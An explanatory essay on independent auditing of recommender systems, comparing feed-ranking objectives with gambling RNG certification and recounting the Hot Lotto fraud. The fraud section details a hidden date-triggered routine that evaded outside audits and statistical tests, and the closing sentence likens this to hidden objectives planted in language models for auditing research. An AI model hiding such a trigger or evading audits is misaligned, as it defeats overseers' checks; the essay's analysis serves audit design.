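# Independent auditing of recommender systems: whether a certificate or self-report can show what a model optimises for

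## What it means to say that a ranking system optimises for something

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as social media posts, videos, hotels or products. The ranking system is the part that orders them. Companies usually say what their recommender systems are for. Meta, for example, explains to users on its public page *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* that Instagram shows content higher when the system predicts it will "provide more value for you".

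In an independent audit of a recommender system, people outside the company try to find out whether statements like that are true. The practice is new, but it has an older model in gambling, where outsiders have long certified the random number generators behind the games. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly audit. To check a claim like Meta's, an auditor first has to settle what would make it true. People who say that a feed "optimises for" something may mean any of several things, which can differ from one another: a company goal, a line in a settings file, the result of a two-week experiment, or a pattern that a researcher found in the output.

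### One feed request

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the source code published by X (formerly Twitter) to trace what happens when a user opens the For You feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts, which it finds using models of the user's interests. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates fifteen probabilities, such as the probability that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The system combines these into one score and multiplies it by a few correction factors. For example, under the published code's default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its score. Further filters, if X has switched them on, remove spam or gore. Finally, the system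 inserts advertisements and displays the feed.

Other large platforms work in much the same way. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes a sequence of moderation, candidate generation and ranking, and quotes YouTube's engineers on cutting a huge stock of videos to a few hundred before scoring. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains why predicted user actions are central to these systems. A company may care about revenue, or about people coming back next year, but a program can't use either goal directly to choose a post for one user right now. Clicks and likes are available immediately for every post, so companies use them as proxies for the larger goals.

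The combining step is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \times P(a)$$

Here *a* stands for each action the model predicts, P(*a*) is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this post, and *w* is the ranking weight, which the company sets. Meta (2023) published such a formula for Explore, Instagram's discovery page. *Instagram Explore*, a set of public notes, reproduces the score as a weight times P(click), plus a weight times P(like), minus a weight times P(see less), and so on. Meta describes the total as its approximation of the value that an item brings to a user. X's 2026 documentation, copied in *X algorithm*, has the same weighted sum. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that actions signalling dislike carry negative weights there, and that the documentation gives no values for any of the weights.

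Real systems are more complicated than this. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of engagement predictions. To this core, they say, the full algorithm often adds hundreds of terms and context-dependent changes to the weights. Some of the added terms do not predict user behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of estimates that an item is clickbait or low-quality news.

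Each prediction model also has a training target, which is the quantity it is trained to predict. For the like model, that is whether a user who saw a post liked it. A model's training target is different from the objective of the whole feed. For example, Meta trains a model to predict "see less" clicks, but its formula subtracts that prediction, so the more accurate the model is, the fewer "see less" clicks the feed should provoke. An engineer could also change the feed without retraining any model, by changing the weight on likes from 1 to 0. So a company document stating that the models learn to predict clicks does not establish that the feed maximises clicks.

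If a system sorts by a single prediction, the training target and the objective are nearly the same. YouTube's use of expected watch time, as Narayanan describes it, comes close to this. Training targets also matter because a company can only put a weight on something that a model predicts. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 chose to train on watches rather than thumbs-up clicks and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches.

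### Stated, configured, launched, revealed

Inside a company, "we maximise X" can mean four things, according to Cunningham and colleagues. X can be a topline goal such as daily active users. It can be a team's goal over six to twelve months, which the team measures against a "holdback" group of users who did not get the new features. It can be the measure in a test of a week or two that helps the company decide whether to launch a new feature. Or it can be the set of terms in the ranking formula.

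Someone who wants to check a public claim needs a slightly different division. The *stated objective* is what the company says the system is for. The *configured objective* is the quantity the running system is set to maximise, including its weights and settings. The *launch metric* is the measure the company uses to decide whether to keep a change. The *revealed objective* is one an observer infers from the system's behaviour, and the company may never have written it down.

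Facebook's feed after 2018 shows how a system can fit one of these descriptions but not another. That year Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions". The stated goal was to show users more from friends and family and less from media and brands. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan reconstructs the formula from Facebook's own descriptions and from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The system predicted the probability of each kind of interaction, multiplied each by a hand-set weight, added them up, and adjusted the sum for how close the user was to the poster. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Meßmer and Degeling add that emoji reactions, including the angry one, at one time counted five times as much as a like.

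In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage had been gaining reach, the opposite of what the company had intended. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that the high comment weight again rewarded divisive posts, which reliably attract comments, though he acknowledges that nobody can know without more internal documents.

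On the configured description, Facebook's feed was optimising for meaningful social interactions, because Facebook had defined a quantity with that name and the system ranked by it. An auditor who compared the live weights with the specification would presumably have found that they matched. On the stated description, the answer is much less clear, because the reshare weight favoured anything that spread, even though the adjustment for closeness favoured friends and family. User surveys do not settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal holdback test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being.

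The launch metric can pull a system away from its stated purpose without appearing in the formula. According to Narayanan, Facebook trained models in early 2021 to recognise posts that users would call "bad for the world", so that it could demote them. The first version suppressed objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one. An auditor who had only the formula would see a small penalty on bad posts but could not tell why it was so small.

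The length of the test also matters. YouTube once lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that judged the change on two weeks of watch time might well have dropped it. Facebook, by contrast, removed most of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years.

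Insiders also do not know whether their weights serve the topline goal, so the configured objective is partly the company's guess at what will. Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms would often like to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, but experiments can cover only a small part of the possible settings, and estimates from ordinary usage data have biases that nobody can credibly remove.

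A platform rarely has just one configured objective. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that recommend something, from the homepage to autoplay, each with its own developers and objectives. Bekavac and Mayer found that the live settings in X's code can differ between experiment groups, so two users may get feeds with different weights at the same time. In 2021, Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts only. A claim about what Facebook's algorithm optimises for must therefore specify a product, a date and sometimes a topic before anyone can test it.

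### Two posts and an unknown weight

An outsider who cannot see the settings can try to infer them from the order of the posts. Suppose a like is worth 1 and a reply is worth an unknown amount, *w*. For one user, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply.

A scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and B scores 0.04 + 0.02*w*, so A leads by 0.06 − 0.01*w*. A ranks first if *w* is below 6, B ranks first if it is above 6, and both score 0.16 if it is exactly 6. An outsider who sees A ranked first learns only that a reply is worth less than six likes. The value of *w* could be 5, 0.5, zero or negative.

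Another pair of posts narrows the range for *w* if the two would tie at a value within that range. Suppose post C has chances of 0.08 and 0.01, and post D has chances of 0.05 and 0.02. They tie when *w* is 3, so if D appears above C, *w* is more than 3. Together with the first observation, this puts *w* between 3 and 6. A pair that ties at 4 would narrow the range again, but a pair that ties at 20 would add nothing. A pair in which one post has the better chance of both a like and a reply would also add nothing, because that post ranks higher for any positive *w*.

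With fifteen predicted actions there are fifteen unknown weights, but the logic is the same. Chen and Jagadish (2026) explain in *The General Stability of Ranking* that each observed pair puts the weights on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights, and many pairs together confine them to the region where all those sides overlap. Every set of weights inside the region gives the same ranking, a point also made in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018). The region can be large. In one of Chen and Jagadish's examples, a committee ranks three job candidates whose scores for aptitude and experience are 97 and 95, 99 and 89, and 84 and 94. If the two weights add up to 1, any weight on aptitude between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same order. Chen and Jagadish want to test whether a published ranking is robust, and a large region shows that it is, but it also makes the weights harder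 for an auditor to determine.

Some of the uncertainty would remain after any number of observations. Multiplying every weight by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the order of the posts unchanged. Rankings can therefore reveal the ratios between weights but not their absolute size, which is why the example could set the weight of a like to 1, assuming that likes count in a post's favour.

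Correlated predictions cause more practical trouble. If every post's chance of a reply were exactly a fifth of its chance of a like, the score would be P(like) × (1 + 0.2*w*). The order would then be the same for every positive *w*, and even a million observed pairs would not help an auditor estimate it. Real posts are less regular, but if posts that draw likes mostly draw replies too, as one would expect, the evidence about *w* comes mainly from the exceptions, and small errors in the probabilities start to matter. If A's chance of a reply had been 0.012 instead of 0.010, the break-even point would have been 7.5 instead of 6. Outsiders cannot see the probabilities and have to estimate them, usually from public counts of what other people did.

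The correction factors can also lead an outsider to infer the wrong weight. Suppose that *w* is 4, so that A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.12, and that A is a reply from an account the user does not follow. X's default settings multiply A's score by 0.5625, which lowers it to about 0.079 and puts B first. An outsider who assumed the plain formula would conclude that *w* is above 6. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because the error is in the assumption about how the system calculates scores.

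A formula that reproduces a ranking may not be the one that produced it. *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (Chen, Manolios and Riedewald, 2024) describes a tool that finds weights to reproduce a given ranking, and tests it on the journalists' vote for the most valuable player in NBA basketball. One formula recovered the top three exactly with 84% of the weight on blocked shots, 14% on assists, 2% on rebounds and none on points scored. When the researchers required points to have at least a tenth of the weight, the tool found a second formula that recovered the same top three with only 49% on blocks. Presumably no journalist voted by either formula. Chen and colleagues say that a function their tool returns may not be the true explanation of the ranking.

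Economists since Paul Samuelson have studied the general problem under the name of revealed preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the method, which first tests whether a record of choices is consistent with maximising anything, and then estimates the set of objectives that would explain the record. This set shrinks to a single ordering only as the amount of data approaches infinity and under an extra smoothness assumption.

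An auditor who can predict a feed under current conditions still needs to know its objective to predict what it will show when conditions change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. A full description of how investors trade today does not determine how they would trade under the tax, because that depends on what they want. A similar problem arises when a feed has to rank a new kind of post, or when there is an election.

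Inference from outputs is still useful, because a bound can be enough to refute a claim. If a company said that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, ranking A above B would be evidence against that claim, provided that the probabilities and the form of the score are right. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) estimated how much weight each reputation signal carried from an AI assistant's choices among hotels, and found a gap between those weights and the stated ones. The study notes that it covers only the choice among hotels already on the list, not how they got there, and that the weights may change from one version of the model to the next.

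### Who checks, and what they can see

A *self-report* is a company's own account of its system. Published code also counts as one until an outsider has matched it to the system that serves users, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders have no way to do this. A *certificate* is a third party's signed statement that a named system met a named standard when the third party examined it. An *audit* is an examination against a stated requirement. It ends in an opinion on whether the company met the requirement, or in a disclaimer, where the auditor declines to reach a conclusion. Certificates and audit opinions are only as informative as the standard behind them. In 2018, for example, a certificate that Facebook's weights matched their specification could have been accurate without helping anyone who was worried that the ranking promoted outrage.

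The checker may be the company's own staff, who can read the design documents and question the engineers but report to the people whose work they are checking. It may be a contractor, such as the firms that carry out the EU's yearly audits, which can get internal access but is paid by the company it examines. Meßmer and Degeling use the term "audit-washing" for platforms that exploit audits to legitimise their existing practices. The checker may also be an academic, journalist, regulator or court that the company does not control. Academics and journalists mostly work from outside the system, while regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over information.

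What the checker can see matters as much as who pays. A checker who sees *outputs only*, from scraped pages, volunteers or sock puppets (test accounts that a researcher runs), can at most infer a revealed objective, with the same ambiguity as in the two-post example. Most research uses only outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study, of news apps, had read source code.

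*Code* shows which actions the system predicts and how the formula combines them, but not necessarily how much each one counts. X's release, for example, omits the live weights. Establishing the configured objective requires access to the *model and settings* of the production system, which serves real users, and the finding applies only to the version and experiment group examined. None of these sources contains the launch metric, which staff use to decide which changes to keep. The evidence for that metric is in *internal documents* such as experiment reports, memos and staff messages. The weights behind "meaningful social interactions" became public because an employee leaked such documents, rather than through an auditor's request.

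## How a random number generator is certified for gambling

A laboratory that certifies a random number generator has most of the access that people who study feeds lack. Its staff read the source code and produce as much output as they need. The regulator can later check that the casino is running the software the laboratory tested.

A random number generator (RNG) supplies the chance outcomes in a game, such as where a roulette ball lands or the order of a deck of cards. Many online games use a software RNG, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The sequence looks random, but anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can compute every number in it. So a laboratory has to check both that the numbers have the right distribution and that nobody can predict them.

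### The properties a regulator requires

The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario regulates gambling in the Canadian province. Its *Random Number Generator (RNG)* rules for electronic games in charitable gaming halls require random numbers to be statistically independent, equally likely, unpredictable and able to pass recognised statistical tests. The generator must be able to produce every possible outcome of the game, and its output must not depend on how much a player bets or how the player plays.

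AGCO also requires the test results to lie within the 99% confidence interval, the range where a sound generator's results would fall 99 times out of 100.

AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* sets similar rules for casino machines but adds that a machine must not change how it works based on its actual hold percentage, the share of bets it has kept so far. A machine that has paid out too much one month must not pay out less the next month to compensate. For online gambling, AGCO's *Game Integrity* requires every generator to be approved by AGCO's Registrar or certified by a registered laboratory before any site uses it.

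### In the laboratory

A supplier might write a generator for an online roulette wheel with 37 numbers, 0 to 36, and submit it to a laboratory for testing. One of the largest laboratories is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private company that has tested gambling equipment since 1989. Its technical standard for online games, GLI-19 (GLI, 2020), describes what a laboratory must do. Regulators can adopt the standard in whole or in part.

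Reviewers begin with the source code. They compare the algorithm with published references where these exist, and look for bias, mistakes, malicious code and undisclosed switches that could affect the result. For casino machines, AGCO also wants the reviewer to follow the code from when the game requests a random number to when it determines the outcome. No other routine may alter the result or bypass it. Output tests alone could easily miss a routine that redraws the number only when a very large bet is about to win, because the laboratory might never place such a bet.

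The reviewers also examine the generator's period, which is the length of the sequence a software RNG produces before it returns to an earlier state and starts to repeat. Card games need a longer period than roulette does, because a deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. A generator with a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion starting points, so if it starts afresh for every shuffle, it can never deal more than that many orders. No feasible number of test deals would reveal which ones were missing, so GLI-19 covers this in the code review.

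Seeding determines how easily an attacker could predict the results. If a generator's seed were its start time in milliseconds, an attacker who knew the start time to within a one-hour window would have only 3.6 million seeds to try. GLI-19 forbids seeding from the time alone and requires the generator to mix in unpredictable outside input at intervals, so that an attacker who learns its internal state can't predict results for long. The generator must withstand a skilled attacker who has modern computers and a copy of the source code. GLI's *iGaming & Esports Random Number Generator Certification* also lists background cycling, in which a generator keeps drawing numbers between games.

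The game must then turn raw numbers into outcomes, a step called scaling, which can introduce bias. Suppose the generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 255, all equally likely, and the programmer divides each by 37 and uses the remainder as the winning number. Because 256 is not a multiple of 37, seven raw values lead to each number from 0 to 33, but only six lead to each of 34, 35 and 36. The raw output would still pass any test of uniformity, but in 37,000 spins each of the last three numbers would come up about 867 times on average instead of 1,000. The programmer could fix this by discarding raw values of 222 and above and drawing again, which GLI-19 permits.

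Laboratories test both stages for this reason. GLI's service page lists DIEHARD, a battery of tests for streams of random numbers, and separate tests on the distribution of outcomes. GLI-19 requires tests on the numbers after scaling or shuffling. The laboratory chooses the tests to suit the game. For example, a serial correlation test checks whether one result helps predict another, and a coupon collector's test measures how long it takes for every number to appear.

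### A chi-square test on 37,000 spins

The chi-square test compares how often each outcome occurred with how often it should have occurred. If the laboratory spins the virtual wheel 37,000 times, it should see each number about 1,000 times. Writing *O* for the observed count of a number, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=0}^{36} \frac{(O_i - 1000)^2}{1000}$$

If every number came up exactly 1,000 times, the sum would be zero. A fair wheel will almost never do this, because each count typically differs from 1,000 by about 31 by chance. The sum for a fair wheel averages 36. This is also the number of degrees of freedom, because the 37 counts must add up to 37,000, so any 36 of them determine the last. For 36 degrees of freedom, the University of Pittsburgh's *Chi-Squared Critical Value Table* gives a 99% critical value of 58.619, which a fair wheel exceeds in about one test in a hundred.

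Suppose 18 numbers come up 1,040 times each, another 18 come up 960 times each, and one comes up 1,000 times. Each of the 36 numbers that are off by 40 contributes 1,600/1,000, or 1.6, so the sum is 57.6 and the wheel narrowly passes. If they were off by 41 instead, the sum would be about 60.5 and the wheel would fail.

The 99% level is how often a fair wheel passes the test, not the probability that a wheel that passes is fair. How often a biased wheel passes depends on the size of the bias and the number of spins. If one number were 10% too likely and the other 36 were slightly less likely to compensate, the average sum would rise by only about 10, to 46, and the wheel would still pass about seven times out of eight. At the usual payout of 35 to 1, a player who knew about the bias would gain an average of about 7% on each bet on that number, rather than losing 2.7%.

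With 370,000 spins, the same bias would raise the average sum by about 100, and the laboratory would almost certainly detect it. GLI-19 calls for enough data to detect significant deviations "with high frequency", but sets no minimum number of draws for software generators. For mechanical devices, such as real wheels, it calls for at least 10,000 game outcomes. On a 37-number wheel that is about 270 per number, so a chi-square test would often miss a modest bias.

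Running more tests also raises the chance of rejecting a good generator. A laboratory that ran seven unrelated tests, and rejected a generator that failed any of them at the 99% level, would reject about 7% of good generators. GLI-19 avoids this by applying the 99% level to the tests collectively.

### What a pass rules out

Passing the chi-square test makes a large imbalance between numbers unlikely, but it gives no evidence about their order. A program that repeatedly counted from 0 to 36 would produce each number exactly 1,000 times in 37,000 spins. Its chi-square sum would be zero, the closest possible fit. A laboratory would detect the pattern immediately with a serial correlation test. But no test on output can show that a sequence is unpredictable to someone who knows how the generator works.

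NIST (2010), the US government's standards institute, warns in the guide to its own test suite that no set of statistical tests can "absolutely certify" a generator for a particular use. Saarinen goes further in *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, arguing that the weakest generators pass NIST's tests easily and that the tests promote false confidence. He is writing about cryptography, but the criticism also applies to gambling, where someone who can predict the next spin can win money. An auditor assessing predictability therefore has good reason to give the code review and the choice of algorithm more weight than the statistical tests.

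With the code review included, a pass is strong evidence that the submitted generator has no large bias or obvious pattern, and that the reviewed code contains no hidden switch. It is not evidence about code that someone installs afterwards, as an insider did in the Hot Lotto fraud in the United States. A pass also doesn't show that a game is good for the people who play it. A casino still keeps 2.7% of what players bet on a fair roulette wheel, and the design of a slot machine with good random numbers can keep people playing longer than they intended.

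### The certificate and the installed software

In 2021 GLI certified the generator and shuffling algorithm of TSG Interactive, an online gambling company. GLI ran statistical tests and inspected the source code, and its *Certificate of Integrity* (2021) reports that the generator produces "unpredictable and statistically random sequences". GLI adds that its findings "do not extend beyond the software and hardware components examined by GLI", and it forbids anyone to present the certificate as a formal approval or a warranty. The detailed report went to the product's owner or an authorised user, so a player who reads the certificate can't see which tests GLI ran or how much data it used.

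Ontario expects more detail in a certificate. Under AGCO's *Internet Gaming Go-Live Compliance Guide*, a certificate must name the laboratory, the company that requested it, the manufacturer, the product, the version number and the standards the laboratory applied. It must also disclose whether any part relies on earlier testing for another regulator. AGCO can ask for the test methods and configurations, and it does not recognise a certificate that restricts how AGCO may use it.

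A certificate can remain in use for years. GLI certified an RNG for Playground Technology in May 2015. GLI re-issued its *Certificate of Integrity* (2020) for that product in June 2025, valid until June 2026, with 2015 still given as the certification date. An unchanged generator's numbers stay as evenly distributed as they were, but attackers' computers improve, and GLI-19 calls for cryptographic strength to be re-evaluated whenever the regulator requires it.

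The certificate matters to a player only if the certified version is the one running. Laboratories and regulators check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If the hash of the installed software matches that of the tested software, the two are, for practical purposes, the same.

GLI-19 requires an online gaming system to be able to make this comparison at least once every 24 hours and on demand. The comparison must cover program files, configurations and any database elements that affect how the system operates. A third party must also be able to check the software independently of the system's own programs, since a tampered-with system could report the expected hash. In casinos, AGCO requires each machine to check its critical software when it starts up, and to become unplayable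 if the check fails. A central monitoring system must also be able to request the hashes remotely. In charitable gaming halls, AGCO's *Part E* lets AGCO demand a check.

When the supplier changes the software, it decides how serious the change is. Under the Ontario guide for online gambling, changes related to AGCO's standards need a new certificate before release, while cosmetic and other unrelated changes do not. The supplier can release an urgent fix to a live problem before it is certified, as long as it submits the fix to a laboratory within five business days. AGCO can inspect the supplier's records of these decisions, but a supplier that wrongly classed a change as cosmetic could run untested code until somebody noticed.

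### Who pays the laboratory, and who oversees it

GLI states on the Playground certificate that gambling operators and suppliers contract it. AGCO does not prescribe who must request a certificate in Ontario, but expects that it will usually be the company that provides the game. For the code review of a casino machine, AGCO accepts a laboratory or a reviewer authorised by the supplier, provided that reviewer was not directly involved in developing the machine. Economists have tested how payment by the audited company affects auditors, in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

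Regulators allow the fee but try to limit the conflict of interest it creates. Under Massachusetts regulations, as published by Justia, a laboratory may accept fees from the companies whose machines it tests, but neither it nor its staff may have a financial interest in any manufacturer or operator. Every six months, the laboratory must give the state's gaming commission a list of what it has invoiced these companies. It must also report any attempt to influence its tests. The commission can audit the laboratory every year, or more often, and can revoke its certification.

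Massachusetts also requires accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. National accreditation bodies assess laboratories against this standard. The British body, UKAS, accredits GLI's laboratory in Wales, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists the tests covered, including those on random number generators. The schedule lists the 2013 version of GLI-19 rather than the 2020 version, but UKAS allows the laboratory to adopt newer versions of test methods already covered. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory is competent to carry out a type of test, but it does not confirm the result of any particular test.

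A regulator can also penalise a laboratory for its mistakes. KNPR's *Gaming Testing Company Agrees To Settlement In Control Board Case* (2018) reported that GLI had agreed to pay $125,000 to settle a three-count complaint in Nevada, the first time the state had disciplined an independent laboratory. According to GGB News' *GLI Pays Settlement in Nevada*, the complaint concerned an electronic table game that GLI had certified in 2016. Regulators said that GLI had certified the game before integrating it with another company's system, although emails showed that the two systems did not act independently. If that is right, GLI's mistake was to leave the other system out of its test. Regulators also alleged that GLI had shown the manufacturer sample reports on its competitors' products.

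GLI's lawyer told the Nevada Gaming Commission that one such incident in more than 8,500 projects was an error rate of 0.00012. This figure includes only the errors that regulators found, so the true rate could be higher. GLI's general counsel said that the regulator, Nevada's Gaming Control Board, "is our client". Suppliers pay the laboratory, but they buy its certificates because regulators accept them, so they would soon have little reason to buy from a laboratory that regulators no longer trusted.

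Operators also face penalties, so they have a reason to insist on certificates. AGCO fined three online operators a total of $70,000 for offering uncertified slot games.

### Could a laboratory certify a ranking system in the same way?

A certificate for an RNG has a clear meaning because AGCO defined the required properties in terms a laboratory can measure before anyone submitted a generator. Meta's statement that Instagram favours posts that will "provide more value for you" has no such definition. A company or regulator could write one for a narrower claim, such as that a reply never counts more than ten times as much as a like, or that no term in the score depends on advertising revenue. More careful measurement will not supply a definition for the broad claim, because people agree about what makes a roulette wheel fair but disagree about what makes a feed valuable. Even a precise definition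 would not be enough, as Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" showed.

The laboratory also knows what distribution to expect before the first spin, because the figure of 1,000 in the chi-square calculation follows from the definition of a fair wheel. Nobody can say in advance how often a feed should show football, or posts from a particular friend, because that depends on the feed's objective, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. An outsider who sees only the output therefore has no expected distribution to test it against.

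An auditor with inside access to the live weights, correction factors and predicted probabilities for a feed request could recompute every score and compare the resulting order with the one the user saw. This would be stricter than a chi-square test, because only one order is correct, apart from ties, and any post out of place would need an explanation. The auditor could therefore check whether the feed followed its configured objective, but would still have to test the predictions separately, by checking whether posts with a 10% predicted chance of a like were liked about 10% of the time.

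An RNG can also stay the same for years, as Playground Technology's certificate suggests. Platforms retrain their models and adjust their weights, and may use several sets of weights at once for different experiment groups. This difference is mostly a practical problem, because a platform could compute a hash for every version of its models and settings, and record which version served which user at what time. GLI-19 already requires the hash to cover configurations, and ranking weights are configurations. Deciding what to do when the hash changes is harder. A reviewer can read a ten-line change to an RNG and see its effect, but nobody can do that with a retrained model. An auditor would therefore have to run expensive tests on each new version, or at least on each one that changed the feed by more than an amount set by regulators.

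Unlike a gambling machine, a recommender system deliberately treats users differently, based on their past behaviour. AGCO forbids a game to take account of how someone plays, which is why 37,000 spins in a laboratory can represent everyone's spins. A thousand feeds shown to test accounts are evidence about similar accounts, but may be poor evidence about a teenager who has used the app every day for three years. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling real users at random, or by checking that the same weights apply to everyone even though the resulting feeds differ. They can't eliminate it without eliminating personalisation. Recommender systems also have no equivalent of AGCO's ban on adjusting a machine based on its actual hold percentage, since they learn from how users respond to what they have already been shown.

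The lack of rechecking is the easiest gap to close. A platform could give a regulator a copy of the code, models and settings that an auditor examined. The regulator could then compare their hashes with those of the live system without warning, as AGCO can with gambling software. The platform would not have to publish anything. Such checks would require a legal duty and skilled staff, but no new technology. They would also have to cover every experiment group, because a match on one server would not show what users in another group were getting.

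## What a gambling certificate can miss: the Hot Lotto fraud and the design of slot machines

For at least three years, Wisconsin's state lottery drew winning numbers with software that differed from the version an outside firm had checked. The lottery had bought its random number generators from the Multi-State Lottery Association (MUSL), an Iowa nonprofit that runs Powerball and other games for state lotteries. Eddie Tipton, MUSL's information security director, had written the software and added a routine that let him predict the winning numbers for draws on certain days of the year.

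### An unclaimed jackpot

The fraud came to light through another MUSL game, Hot Lotto. Players chose five numbers from 1 to 47 and one from 1 to 19, which gives about 29 million combinations (Culler, 2017, *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand*). On 29 December 2010, one ticket, bought six days earlier at a shop in Des Moines, matched all six numbers and won $16.5 million.

Rob Sand, who later prosecuted the case, told the story in A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022). Nobody made a credible claim for almost a year. A Canadian lawyer gave the right serial number, but he described himself in a way that didn't match the buyer on the shop's video. On the last possible day, a New York lawyer claimed the prize for a trust in Belize. His side refused to say who had bought the ticket and eventually withdrew the claim. The Iowa Lottery asked the state's attorney general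 to investigate. When investigators released the video in 2014, people who knew Tipton recognised his voice.

A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015 on circumstantial evidence. According to a summary of the case by the legal database Midpage (2017), he had access to the draw machines in November 2010, there were gaps in the camera footage, and someone had since wiped the machines. Prosecutors suggested he had used a program that deleted itself.

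Better evidence turned up in Wisconsin, which had taken three MUSL generators out of service in 2013 and stored them in a locked space without wiping them. *Criminal Complaint* (Special Agent Freymiller, 2016) reports that a consultant found a file on them containing a routine that replaced the normal generator on three days of the year, if the draw was on a Wednesday or Saturday and after 8 p.m. The routine then produced numbers from a starting point that Tipton could reconstruct. Four draws of Megabucks, a Wisconsin game, met these conditions between December 2007 and December 2010. When the consultant recreated the conditions of each draw on the original machines, they produced the winning numbers.

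Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had claimed the first of those jackpots, worth $2 million. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton gave him index cards with several sets of numbers and told him one set would win.

The Iowa Supreme Court overturned Tipton's conviction in June 2017 for reasons unrelated to the forensic evidence. It found that the state had charged the tampering too late, and it ordered a new trial on the charge of trying to redeem the ticket. The court also held that the trial judge could exclude evidence that machines from 2011 and 2012 were clean, because too little could be inferred from it about the machines used in 2010. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with today's version of a system should be equally cautious about inferring that last year's version was clean.

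By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty. In August 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison. The judge also ordered him to pay $2.2 million in restitution, The Gazette reported. MUSL later agreed to pay $4.3 million to settle a class action by players, according to WHDH's *Lottery group settles with winner who sought bigger prize*.

### What the outside firm had examined

MUSL submitted its code for outside verification before lotteries used it. The consultant found that the altered file from the Wisconsin machines differed from the one MUSL would have submitted. According to an April 2016 news report, *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, the code was added after a security firm had audited the machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) highlighted that detail in *Hacking Lottery Machines*.

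Rhodes gave investigators a different account. He said Tipton had told him that he compiled the program (turned the source code into a runnable file) in front of a video camera while an external auditor watched online. Tipton supposedly slipped in his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. Rhodes was a co-defendant repeating what a friend had told him, and he spoke under an agreement with prosecutors, so his account is weaker evidence than the comparison of the files. If it is true, though, a different check would have been needed to stop Tipton.

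If Tipton changed the file after the audit, comparing cryptographic hashes would have revealed the change. A matching checksum would not have ruled out tampering, because a checksum is a short number meant to catch accidental errors, and a programmer can adjust a file to produce the same simple checksum. This isn't feasible with a modern cryptographic hash.

If he swapped the file while the auditor was watching, the auditor may have recorded the rigged version as the approved one, and every later comparison would have matched. To prevent this, the auditor would have had to compile the reviewed source code on its own computer and take the reference hash from the result. Rhodes also said that the altered file would be copied onto any further generators, so one mistake could have spread to several states.

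Tipton had many opportunities to tamper with the machines. Lottery staff told investigators that he helped deliver them in 2004, would have had remote access at times for maintenance, and was involved in a software update in late 2007, shortly before the first rigged Wisconsin draw. He was also present at some of Wisconsin's security audits.

### Why statistical tests pass a generator like this

Wisconsin held 314 Megabucks draws from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010, and Tipton's routine chose the numbers in four of them. Each draw picked six numbers from 49, so each number should have come up about 38 times, and chance would typically move that count up or down by about six. The four rigged draws could have added at most four to any count, so a chi-square test would have had almost no chance of detecting them. The numbers in a rigged draw also looked ordinary, such as the 7, 10, 35,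 38, 45 and 49 that won for Rhodes.

A laboratory can generate millions of draws in an afternoon, but they all have the same date. The added routine takes effect only on three days of the year, and only when they fall on one of two days of the week, which is about one date in 425. On any other date the generator is as random as the one the outside firm approved, so more draws that day would not reveal the routine. In the roulette example, by contrast, ten times as many spins would have exposed the bias that the first test missed.

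A tester who set the clock to the evening of Wednesday 29 December and ran the same draw twice on the same machine should have seen the same six numbers. With a sound generator, the chance of that is about one in 14 million. But the tester would have had to suspect the date. The trigger could instead have been the size of the jackpot or an unusual sequence of key presses, and a trigger that depends on 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible combinations. Researchers who plant hidden objectives in language models to see whether auditors can find them face the same difficulty.

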